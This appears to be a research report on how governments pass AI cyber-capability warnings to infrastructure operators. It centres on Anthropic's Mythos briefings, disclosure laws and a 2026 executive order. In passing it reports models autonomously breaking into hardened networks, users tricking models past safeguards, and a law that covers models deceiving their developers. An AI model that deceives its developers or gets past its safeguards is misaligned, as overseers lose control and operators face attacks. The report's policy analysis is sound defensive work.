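# Security agencies as intermediaries between AI companies and critical infrastructure

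## What a capability warning is and who passes it on

Critical infrastructure means the systems a country cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, hospitals, banking and telecommunications. Computers control most of it, and attackers get into those computers through software flaws or setup mistakes. The most advanced AI models can now find and exploit such weaknesses with little human help. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, usually see each advance first and have begun to tell governments about it.

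The news then passes through security agencies, which are government bodies that gather intelligence from foreign networks, defend domestic ones, or do both. The agencies decide how much to pass on to operators, the organisations that run infrastructure, and in what form. Passing on too little may leave a power company unprepared, but passing on too much may show attackers what to try or reveal how the government learned something. Agencies have warned industry about hostile hackers since the 1990s, but mostly about attacks already under way or flaws already found.

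### Three kinds of notice

Most of the information operators receive is far more specific than news about an AI model. A threat indicator is a technical trace of an attack, such as the internet address of a server that attackers use or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a service through which computers exchange these traces in a standard format called Structured Threat Information Expression (CISA, 2022). An operator can block a listed address at its firewall and search old logs for earlier connections to or from it.

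A vulnerability notice identifies a flaw to fix in a particular piece of software or a particular organisation's system. In December 2021 the Apache Software Foundation disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many products use to keep logs, and released a corrected version. Operators then had the laborious but finite task of finding their copies of Log4j, updating them, and shielding the machines they could not update immediately.

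A capability warning is a notice that an AI model can now do something dangerous, issued before anyone knows of a particular attack. A recent example is *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing part of Britain's signals intelligence service, GCHQ. The NCSC published it on 1 December 2026, after two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest practice network that British government testers had built. It advised exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a trade news report.

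A capability warning identifies neither a flaw nor an attacker, so an operator who reads one has no product to patch and no address to block. The operator can still speed up work it should already have been doing, ask for more money, and rehearse a recovery. Some warnings are even vaguer. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the security company Frenos had asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Three of them produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Frenos did not name the models, so a water company could not tell whether those three were on public sale.

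### Who is involved

Two government bodies test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures what new models can do so that governments can prepare. It then works with the NCSC, which writes advice for businesses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes this division of labour. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does similar testing.

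The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's most sensitive systems. CISA, a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, helps private operators and civilian government offices defend themselves. Britain gave much of that defensive job to the NCSC, which is part of an intelligence service. The American separation of civilian defence from intelligence is incomplete, because the U.S. Code's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center* requires the federal cyber centre to include representatives of both intelligence agencies and operators.

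Each sector also has its own authority. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency is responsible for water and the Treasury for banking. British financial firms answer to the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA told firms to keep up with NCSC publications in a joint statement on frontier AI with the UK Treasury. AI companies fall outside this scheme. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) covered a report that urged the US government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency.

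Private companies own most infrastructure in both countries, so an agency usually has to persuade operators rather than order them to act. Operators' resources differ enormously. When Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the largest banks to warn them in person (RTÉ, *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*). JPMorgan Chase, which was invited, had already joined Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy in founding an alliance to plan for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). By contrast, most of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve a few thousand people or fewer. Many employ no security specialist, and their managers don't get warnings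 in person from the Treasury Secretary.

Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which sit between the agencies and the operators, are membership bodies through which an industry sector exchanges security information. They go back to the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), in which President Bill Clinton told officials to encourage operators to create such a centre. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the original idea as one centre for everybody. According to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, the government then asked each sector to set up its own. ND-ISAC's *Full History of NDISAC* dates the financial firms' centre to 1999. Nineteen information technology companies later formed another, which Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001) counted as the fourth.

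Clinton's directive already had to address a problem that AI has made pressing, which is how to warn operators without revealing sensitive information. It gave the FBI a new warning centre, whose staff would remove sensitive details from intelligence before sending it to operators and to the ISAC. The directive favoured voluntary participation by companies and ordered a study of whether classification was necessary and how it affected the useful sharing of information. A newer plan would add an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, but *AI Integrity* (2026) objects that it would serve the sectors that use AI and leave out the companies that develop the most advanced models.

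### Rules for handling information

Governments classify information when its disclosure could harm national security. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in increasing order of the damage a leak could do. Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret, and Official covers ordinary government business. To read a secret document, a person must have a clearance, which a government grants after a background check, and a reason to see that particular document. Disclosure to anyone else can be a crime. *ICD 710*, a rule from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires American intelligence staff to use the lowest appropriate level, but an operator whose staff have no clearances cannot see even Confidential documents.

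The usual way to share a classified report more widely is a tearline, a version that leaves out sources and methods. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive, requires the facts and judgements in a tearline to match the original. An agency must answer an urgent request for a tearline within 24 hours and a routine one generally within seven days, and it may refuse if it gives a reason. Raw threat reports that identify specific American targets, places or methods of attack must come with an unclassified tearline. A capability warning doesn't identify a target or place, so whether this requirement applies depends on how broadly an agency interprets "methods of attack".

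For unclassified but sensitive material, security staff use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) gives the current definitions:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who were given it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
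| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but never through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Unlike classification markings, Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels have no legal force (CISA, *Traffic Light Protocol*, 2022), and compliance rests on trust. A document can carry both. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, an advisory on Mythos and similar models from New Zealand's NCSC (a separate body from the British NCSC), is marked "UNCLASSIFIED" and "TLP:CLEAR".

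The labels cause the most difficulty for small organisations. An ISAC's management can send an amber notice to members, but a member cannot pass it to another member that is not its client. A utility that pays an outside firm for its cybersecurity cannot show that firm an amber notice without the sender's permission. The people who would do the work may therefore be unable to read the notice unless the sender allowed for this in advance.

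The labels do not override statutes either. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing act) gives certain protections to threat indicators that companies share with federal agencies, and obliges those agencies to share them with one another. While Congress was debating the bills, the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* (2015) cautioned that they might do little to reduce companies' reluctance to share. The law is about technical indicators, and a judgement about what an attacker could do with a model fits that category poorly at best.

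### The five steps of a warning

The British warning of December 2026 went through five steps: discovery in the company, disclosure to government, assessment, translation into advice, and action by the operator. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) had proposed a similar route for the United States, based on interviews with 66 experts. In that proposal, "finders" report a dangerous capability to a government "coordinator", who passes the serious cases to "defenders". The paper also lists where such a system breaks down, and examples have occurred in the two years since.

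Companies normally discover a capability when they test a model before release. They can miss one, since new abilities sometimes emerge unexpectedly and go unnoticed for a while. Several of the experts interviewed for the 2024 proposal doubted that existing tests capture the dangers they worry about. They added that a test made for one company's model may not work on another's, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell which company's warning is more serious.

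Disclosure to a government depends largely on the company's goodwill. Companies fear that officials will leak trade secrets or that bad news will damage their reputation, and their written promises leave them room to withhold information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's commitment to share information half marks because it used words like "may" and "aim to". A company can also tell the wrong people, or too few. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic was privately warning top American officials about Mythos, yet three weeks later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had no access to the model while some other agencies were using it.

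Assessment means that someone in government checks the company's findings. AISI did this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network from a series it built in consultation with the NCSC. The network had stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, and nobody had planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12.

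For an operator, the result is strong evidence that the models can get through a hardened network on their own, but weaker evidence about what a criminal with an ordinary account could do, because AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that are on in public use. Assessments also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

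Translation makes the finding usable by people without a clearance or a background in AI. The NCSC published its post quickly, on the same day as AISI's result. Agencies can fail at this step by holding the finding back, or by publishing advice so general that it no longer conveys the finding. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* summarises a letter in which the British government recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. That advice may well be correct, since a patched machine resists both, but it gives managers no reason to treat this letter differently from the last one.

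Timing makes the choice harder. The 2024 proposal called for warning defenders early and privately, because they gain time only while attackers either do not know of the capability or cannot get a model that has it. A public warning can alert attackers to the capability. The delay before attackers can get such a model is also shrinking. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* quotes the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence agency, as saying that it is no longer safe to assume hostile actors lag the best models by many months.

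Only the operator can take the last step, which is to act on the warning. Sabin describes utilities that lack staff and money, and that risk interrupting a service people need when they test or upgrade a system. Industrial equipment can also react badly to unexpected network traffic. A manager who reads a capability warning and does nothing may have weighed a certain outage against a possible attack.

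The 2024 proposal includes a hypothetical case in which this step goes well. A company finds that its unreleased model can break into infrastructure, and the coordinator alerts CISA. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to search several sectors for flaws, and operators patch them. When a hostile state builds an equally capable model a year later, its attacks have minimal effect. Real operators would be slower, and the scenario leaves out who would pay for the patching. The mechanism is still plausible, but it depends on turning one capability warning into many vulnerability notices. Someone has to run the model against the software a water utility uses, then tell the utility what to fix.

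## How Anthropic warned the US government about Claude Mythos

Anthropic told the US government about Mythos voluntarily, while the Trump administration was trying to cut the company out of federal work. Several agencies heard about the model before its launch in April 2026, but CISA could not use it until June. Most details come from anonymous officials and company staff, since the NSA, CISA and Anthropic have declined nearly every request for comment.

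### The private warning

Axios reported that by late March Anthropic was telling senior officials that its unreleased model, Mythos, made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. It named neither the officials nor its sources. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts that a misconfigured publishing system had already exposed a draft blog post about Mythos, in which Anthropic predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could cope with. Anyone who read the coverage, including hospital security managers and criminals, learned roughly as much as Axios said the officials were told.

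Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) mentioned "ongoing discussions with US government officials" but named no agency. In Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), an unnamed Anthropic official said that CISA and CAISI were among those briefed, and that the company had explained both the offensive and the defensive uses of the model before any external release. The only person on the record is Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who said at a public event on 13 April that the company was discussing Mythos with the administration.

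The date of the briefings is unclear from the official's wording. Some Glasswing partners had been using Mythos for several weeks by 7 April. If "external release" includes their access, CISA knew about the model in March at the latest. If the official meant the public announcement, CISA may have had only a few days' notice.

### Briefing and access

A briefing gives an agency the company's own account of a model. Agency staff can pass that account to operators, estimate when similar models will spread, and urge everyone to patch faster. But they can't check whether the account is right, and some officials suspected it wasn't. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using the model to win friends in government. Platformer reported that Anthropic had offered to help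 the government evaluate Mythos, but in early April it was unclear whether anyone had accepted.

Agency staff with access to the model can test the company's claims themselves and turn its capability warning into vulnerability notices for the software that operators use. The Departments of Energy and the Treasury wanted Mythos partly because it would help them work out which companies and local governments were exposed.

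In Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), one person familiar with the federal discussions said that Mythos was no "magical silver bullet", because even with access, staff would have to confirm each flaw it reported and decide what to do about it. An agency that confirms a flaw may also have to wait until the software's maker has a fix ready before announcing it.

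### Who could use the model, April to July

In mid-April, Politico reported that CAISI was testing Mythos's hacking ability, but Reuters could not confirm this (Rajan, 2026, *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*). Days later, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cited two unnamed people who said the NSA was using the model. One of them said other parts of the Defense Department were too. Neither explained what the NSA was doing with it.

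CISA, which coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, had been briefed on Mythos but had no access to it, two unnamed sources told Axios. More than 40 companies and other organisations had access, including JPMorgan Chase, which could search its own systems with Mythos about two months before CISA could use it. Security teams in critical infrastructure often rely on CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first, and in April CISA could tell them only what Anthropic had said.

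Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon explains part of the delay. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", a label that bars it from military contracts, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. The General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian government, then removed Anthropic from its catalogues, according to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, so the dispute also affected civilian agencies that had no part in it.

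A judge blocked the designation in March, but civilian officials did not simply resume using the products. In April, the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, told Cabinet departments that the administration was preparing safeguards to let them use a modified version of Mythos, but he gave no timetable, according to *White House Moves to Deploy Mythos Amid Legal Feud With Anthropic*. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* reported that several sources would not discuss Mythos while the lawsuit was pending.

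The dispute can't be the whole explanation, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department and was using Mythos anyway. CISA had also lost staff and money over the previous year, though Axios could not establish whether these losses slowed it down. Another obstacle was the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. Five unnamed people told Nextgov/FCW that the office had not properly briefed agency technology chiefs on Mythos, and one described a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic. Another said the office had in some cases lobbied for wider access. Anthropic briefed the technology chiefs itself in early May.

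On 2 June Anthropic offered Mythos to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, subject to security checks. The offer followed several weeks of work with the US government and others, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). CISA received full access around 10 June, according to two unnamed people, one of them a US official, in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. The official said the White House had still not set clear rules for how CISA should use it.

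The most alarming evidence about Mythos came from a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June, where Senator Mark Warner, citing NSA head General Joshua Rudd, said the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) later reported a milder version from an unnamed official, who said the model had found flaws in the systems, a lesser feat than breaking into them. The NSA declined to comment, so operators could not tell which had happened or what defences the model had faced.

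The government's next warning came from Amazon rather than Anthropic. Also on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary because he was worried that users could trick Anthropic's newest models into ignoring their safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Within about a day, the administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, the earlier version that CISA had just received. Administration officials said Anthropic had failed to comply with a new executive order on vetting models. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable.

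*CISA Deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026) relays a Reuters report that CISA was using Mythos by July to search government code for flaws. Reuters cited three unnamed sources, two of whom said the model had found a large number. The team doing the work tests the security of federal agencies. None of the sources described CISA running the model on software that water or power companies use. These companies may benefit indirectly where they run the same products as the government, but CISA has not disclosed which code it searched or how serious the flaws were.

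### What California told its public bodies

State governments had to write their own advice while this was going on. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), part of the governor's Office of Emergency Services, published a six-page bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), on 28 April, three weeks after the launch. Nearly all its information about the model comes from Anthropic, including the claims that Mythos finds unknown flaws, turns many of them into working attacks, and scores near the top of almost every existing cyber test. It takes one description of the model from the security company Palo Alto Networks, which was relaying what Anthropic had said. The bulletin also gives the release date as 14 April, a week after the actual date.

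Cal-CSIC cited no federal agency on what Mythos could do and mentioned CISA only as a place to report incidents. The centre may have heard more in private, but a careful reader of the news could have put together everything in its text. There is no visible sign that the confidential briefings in Washington gave this group of operators any more information.

The bulletin also left out the findings that would have helped a water utility most. Anthropic's system card, the technical document published with the model, reports that outside testers had Mythos attack several simulated networks. It took over a corporate network, which would take an expert more than ten hours, but that network had no active defences and little monitoring. It failed on a simulation of operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The testers regarded their results as a minimum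 because Mythos kept improving as they let it work longer. Even so, a utility manager deciding what to protect first would want to know that the office network looked like the easier target.

Cal-CSIC added an interpretation for public bodies. It told their leaders to expect less time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and acknowledged that many public bodies patch slowly because shutting a system down interrupts a public service. It advised them to immediately turn on multi-factor authentication, replace default passwords and take administrative pages off the open internet. Within 30 to 90 days, they should patch critical flaws faster, divide up their networks so that an intruder can't move freely, and examine the outside firms they depend on. Most of this advice would be sound against any attacker, but managers can cite the deadlines when they ask for funding.

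Cal-CSIC marked the bulletin TLP:CLEAR, which allows public sharing, but the standard warning on every page is contradictory. It exempts TLP:CLEAR documents from its handling rules, then prohibits releasing "this document" to the public or the media without approval. A cautious clerk could easily conclude that the bulletin must not be shared outside the organization.

California also pays for its public bodies to join the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A city-owned water department can therefore receive alerts at no charge, while a privately owned water company has to get them another way.

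### What the law requires developers to report

Anthropic briefed the US government voluntarily, and another developer could have stayed silent. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report some things to government, but none is designed to warn infrastructure operators.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate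 authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definitions leave out much of what Anthropic warned about in March. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs closely would probably not qualify. Discovering that a model has a dangerous ability does not count as an incident. Most of the listed incidents require that someone has already been hurt or serious damage has occurred. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

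The reports then stay mostly inside government. The Office of Emergency Services and the state's attorney general may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", a list that does not include operators. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries of internal risk. The codified text on the legal site Counsel Stack exempts both kinds of report from public records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual account of incidents using anonymised, combined details.

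Developers submit these reports through Cal-CSIC, the centre that wrote the Mythos bulletin. Its staff could in principle learn of a dangerous model from a confidential summary and then warn the state's water departments in general terms. The law doesn't require them to, and a warning that revealed the developer's findings might breach the confidentiality rules.

Operators can benefit directly only from the law's publication requirement. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new model, and can do so in a system card. The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. A utility would have to find the document and work out what it means for its own equipment. Cal-CSIC, which has more staff and expertise, did not fully manage this in April.

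New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state after determining that one occurred. The office that will oversee them is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates the cybersecurity of banks and insurers. The department could warn those firms more easily than California's emergency office could warn a private utility, but the Act does not require it to.

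The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. Serious incidents include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which the operator already knows about by the time it is reported. A voluntary code of practice comes closer to a capability warning, because developers that sign it agree to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the European market. The AI Office must protect confidential information in the reports it receives, and has no duty to tell a power company what they contain.

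## The view that intelligence agencies should control the channel

Some people in Washington want intelligence agencies to hear about a dangerous model first, judge how serious the danger is, and decide who else should know and how much to tell them. They think it was right that the NSA was using Mythos in the spring of 2026, about two months before CISA could. President Trump's executive order of 2 June made part of this view policy by letting the NSA's director decide which models count as dangerous.

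### The case for it

A company can compare a new model with its own earlier ones, but it can't see what Chinese or Russian state hackers are already able to do. The urgency of a warning depends on how the model's abilities compare with theirs. If a hostile service has had the same ability for a year, operators should look for intruders who are already inside. If it is two years behind, they have time to replace weak systems in an orderly way. Only an agency that intercepts foreign communications and watches foreign hacking units has much chance of knowing which advice to give.

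These agencies can also run tests that nobody else can. Outside testers such as AISI work on simulated networks, while the NSA defends the government's classified ones and, according to Senator Warner, its director already knows what Mythos does to them. The NSA also knows of flaws and attack methods that have not been published. A model may do well on a public test because its training data described the answers, but that data can't have described a flaw that only the NSA knows, so testing whether the model finds it measures skill rather than recall. Such a test has to stay secret, since publishing it would spoil it and reveal the flaws to attackers.

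Warnings can also help attackers. Attackers who read that AI models can now take over a certain make of pump controller know which controller to try. If an agency announces that a foreign group is already doing this, the group will learn that someone is watching and change its methods, and the agency may learn nothing more. Intelligence officers weigh these risks every day. They can also warn quietly, by telling a manufacturer about a flaw and letting the fix go out in an ordinary update.

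Parts of this case have support outside government. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and O'Brien call advanced AI a national security challenge and welcome classified tests. Their colleague Theo Bearman adds that government testers may not keep up with the number of new models, and he wants qualified outsiders to test them too.

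The arguments about comparison and testing support a role for intelligence agencies in assessing a model, but not in deciding who hears the result, since the NSA could give its verdict to CISA to distribute. Only the fear of a tip-off supports control over the warning, and a tearline is meant to deal with that. The best reply to the tearline point is that only someone who knows the source can tell which harmless-looking detail would expose it.

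### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its third section, on new models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a review, in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department.

Clause (a) directs the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. The wording doesn't make clear whether the director sets the threshold or only applies it. Rosen and O'Brien interpret this to mean that the three agencies set the threshold together and the director then decides which models meet it. On either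 reading, CISA's director can advise on a particular model but can't overrule the NSA.

The same clause lets the agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention operators. Nothing in the order requires anyone to tell a hospital or a water company that a model has met the threshold, so a designation could be known only to the government and the developer. That is a serious gap if the order is supposed to be a channel for capability warnings.

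Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered model. It may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality and use. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, and the partners get early access so they can better protect critical infrastructure.

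Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a review before public release, but the order places them before release to the partners. JPMorgan Chase got access to Mythos before CISA did, and a company that followed the framework would reverse that sequence. A bank or power company on the partner list might wait up to a month longer for the model, but it might benefit from whatever the government found in the meantime, though the order doesn't commit the government to sharing those findings. The order also gives no criteria for choosing partners, so a small utility has no way to apply.

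Under clause (c), the section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. On the day of signing, the White House posted on social media that "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Developers can therefore ignore the framework. But clause (c) limits only this section, and within two weeks the administration had used export controls, a separate legal power, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers will take that into account when deciding whether to volunteer.

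The order's second section requires CISA to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Jam Kraprayoon, another of the institute's researchers, warned that a powerful model alone won't protect hospitals with tight budgets and small security teams. Other clauses provide for faster defence of military and civilian government systems, a search for grant money and more hiring. The attorney general is to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Under its closing provisions, the order creates no enforceable rights, so an operator can't sue if it isn't warned.

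The agencies had until 1 August to design the AI model evaluation framework. On 4 August the White House went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies, but had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Forlini could not establish whether national security was the reason for it.

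*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) draws on people who were briefed to describe a framework for closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks. One source said that officials had not clearly defined either phrase. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are almost ready for launch, and the government would hold them in high-security environments, log all access and limit use by the company's own staff. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be exempt. This is a problem for the case for intelligence agency control, because no one can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, and operators would get only a warning about it.

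The tip-off argument justifies keeping the tests secret, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the rules secret, since an attacker gains little from knowing how long a review lasts or who may apply to be a partner.

### What changed from the leaked draft

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with the heads of the main AI companies invited to the Oval Office. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, according to Lawfare. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

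Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published details from a leaked copy. The main difference is that the draft offered the government access for up to 90 days instead of 30. The powers of the security agencies hardly changed. PPC Land quoted draft clauses under which the NSA's director already made the determination in consultation with the same officials. The Washington Times (2026) described the same classified benchmarking and joint choice of trusted partners.

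SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported that the draft called on companies to give infrastructure operators early access. The third section of the signed order does not explicitly request this, but SiliconANGLE may have been paraphrasing the clause on trusted partners, which remains in the signed order.

Losing 60 days weakens the testing that the case for intelligence agencies relies on. Bearman points out that outside testers have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allow them. But a three-month wait would have hurt the companies commercially in a year when rivals released a stronger model every few months.

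### Gold Eagle

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Because it handles vulnerability notices, it is where information about a model's abilities could be turned into notices of specific flaws that operators can fix.

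The Treasury manages the Gold Eagle clearinghouse with help from CISA and the Defense Department, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The NSA's only public role is the consultation that the order requires. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't said which agency would run the clearinghouse from day to day. Gold Eagle has no power to make a company fix anything.

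Gold Eagle takes in reports of software flaws, many of them found with AI. The reports arrive through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to the law firm Steptoe, anyone may report a flaw, anonymously if they wish. Software then removes duplicates, checks whether each flaw is real and ranks the reports. The government also plans to search for flaws itself with closed models, including Mythos.

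The CERT Coordination Center, a team at the same institute, receives the ranked reports and can privately contact a product's maker to arrange a fix. At launch, officials were still building a way to tell participants about flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Operators should then receive a patch, or advice on which patch to install first. The official descriptions include no provision for telling operators what a new model can do.

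The White House said that open-source software groups and infrastructure companies had joined, but named none of them. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, did not say which developers were involved, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). SC Media expected Anthropic to take part. Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found no guidance on how to join or how the government would keep submissions confidential.

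It is hard to say what Gold Eagle has delivered. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws, but the launch statement didn't say how many had been received or fixed, and neither CISA nor the Treasury appears to have published a number since. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes a reporting tool that the two agencies released in mid-August. In September, a law firm's client alert, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), presented Gold Eagle as one of several new options for companies with flaws to report.

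Specialists had doubts from the start. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling software flaws, argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that finding flaws was never the hard part. Software makers had patched 97 of the nearly 1,600 confirmed flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. She told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center lacks the analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also doubts that one central ranking can suit a hospital, a bank and a federal agency, which run different systems and can't shut them down at the same times.

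Others questioned whether the country needed it. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard had all just started similar projects. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Corridor, pointed out that Congress had given the job to CISA. Moussouris said that the Treasury had neither the mission nor the working relationships. A database of unfixed flaws is also an obvious target for attackers, and FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) covered a hearing that followed a breach of a different Treasury system.

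Participation is voluntary, and companies have reasons to stay away. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warned that a bank reporting its security flaws could attract regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that firms had seen little detail about what protection they would get.

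Even sceptics saw a use for government involvement in helping people choose which flaws to patch first. The government knows things about hostile states' plans that a software company doesn't. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it is an important role for government. The intelligence agencies make this argument themselves, and it is a good one, but it only requires the NSA to contribute to the ranking of flaws.

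### The White House AI task force

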